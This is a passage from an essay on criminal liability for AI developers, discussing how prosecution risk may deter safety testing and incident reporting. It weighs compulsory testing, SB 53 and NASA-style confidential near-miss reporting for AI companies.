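There is already some sign of this effect. METR wrote that, while investigating the July break-in, it was conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. A prosecutor reading such a report should remember that the investigators wanted companies to keep inviting them.

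One reply is that criminal law punishes deploying an agent despite a known risk, not testing it. A company that finds a problem in testing and waits for the sign-off is safer from prosecution than one that ignores the same results, and its patients are safer too. This reply works well when the danger is easy to fix. It is less reassuring to a company that discovers a danger it can neither remove nor easily justify, and that might wish it had never run the test. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly addresses the temptation to avoid testing, because it requires the person to have already believed the danger was highly probable.

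Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that would let a government body or neutral experts make sure developers investigate risks properly. If testing is compulsory, a company can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant, because skipping the test is itself a breach. This seems the better answer, though it depends on regulators who know which tests to demand. SB 53 is only a partial solution because it lets each company write its own framework.

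Lawmakers could also limit the use of some records as evidence while still holding people liable for ignoring them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports against them unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Under medical device rules, a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused the harm. Lawmakers could give AI companies similar protection when they voluntarily report near misses. Prosecutors would lose some evidence, but without that protection companies might never write many of those reports.

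Extending that protection to every internal safety document would be a mistake. Companies would label ordinary decisions as safety reviews, and an executive who had read a forecast of one death a year could keep the forecast from the jury. A prosecutor should be able to use the hospital memo because the engineer wrote it for the person who had to decide on the release.
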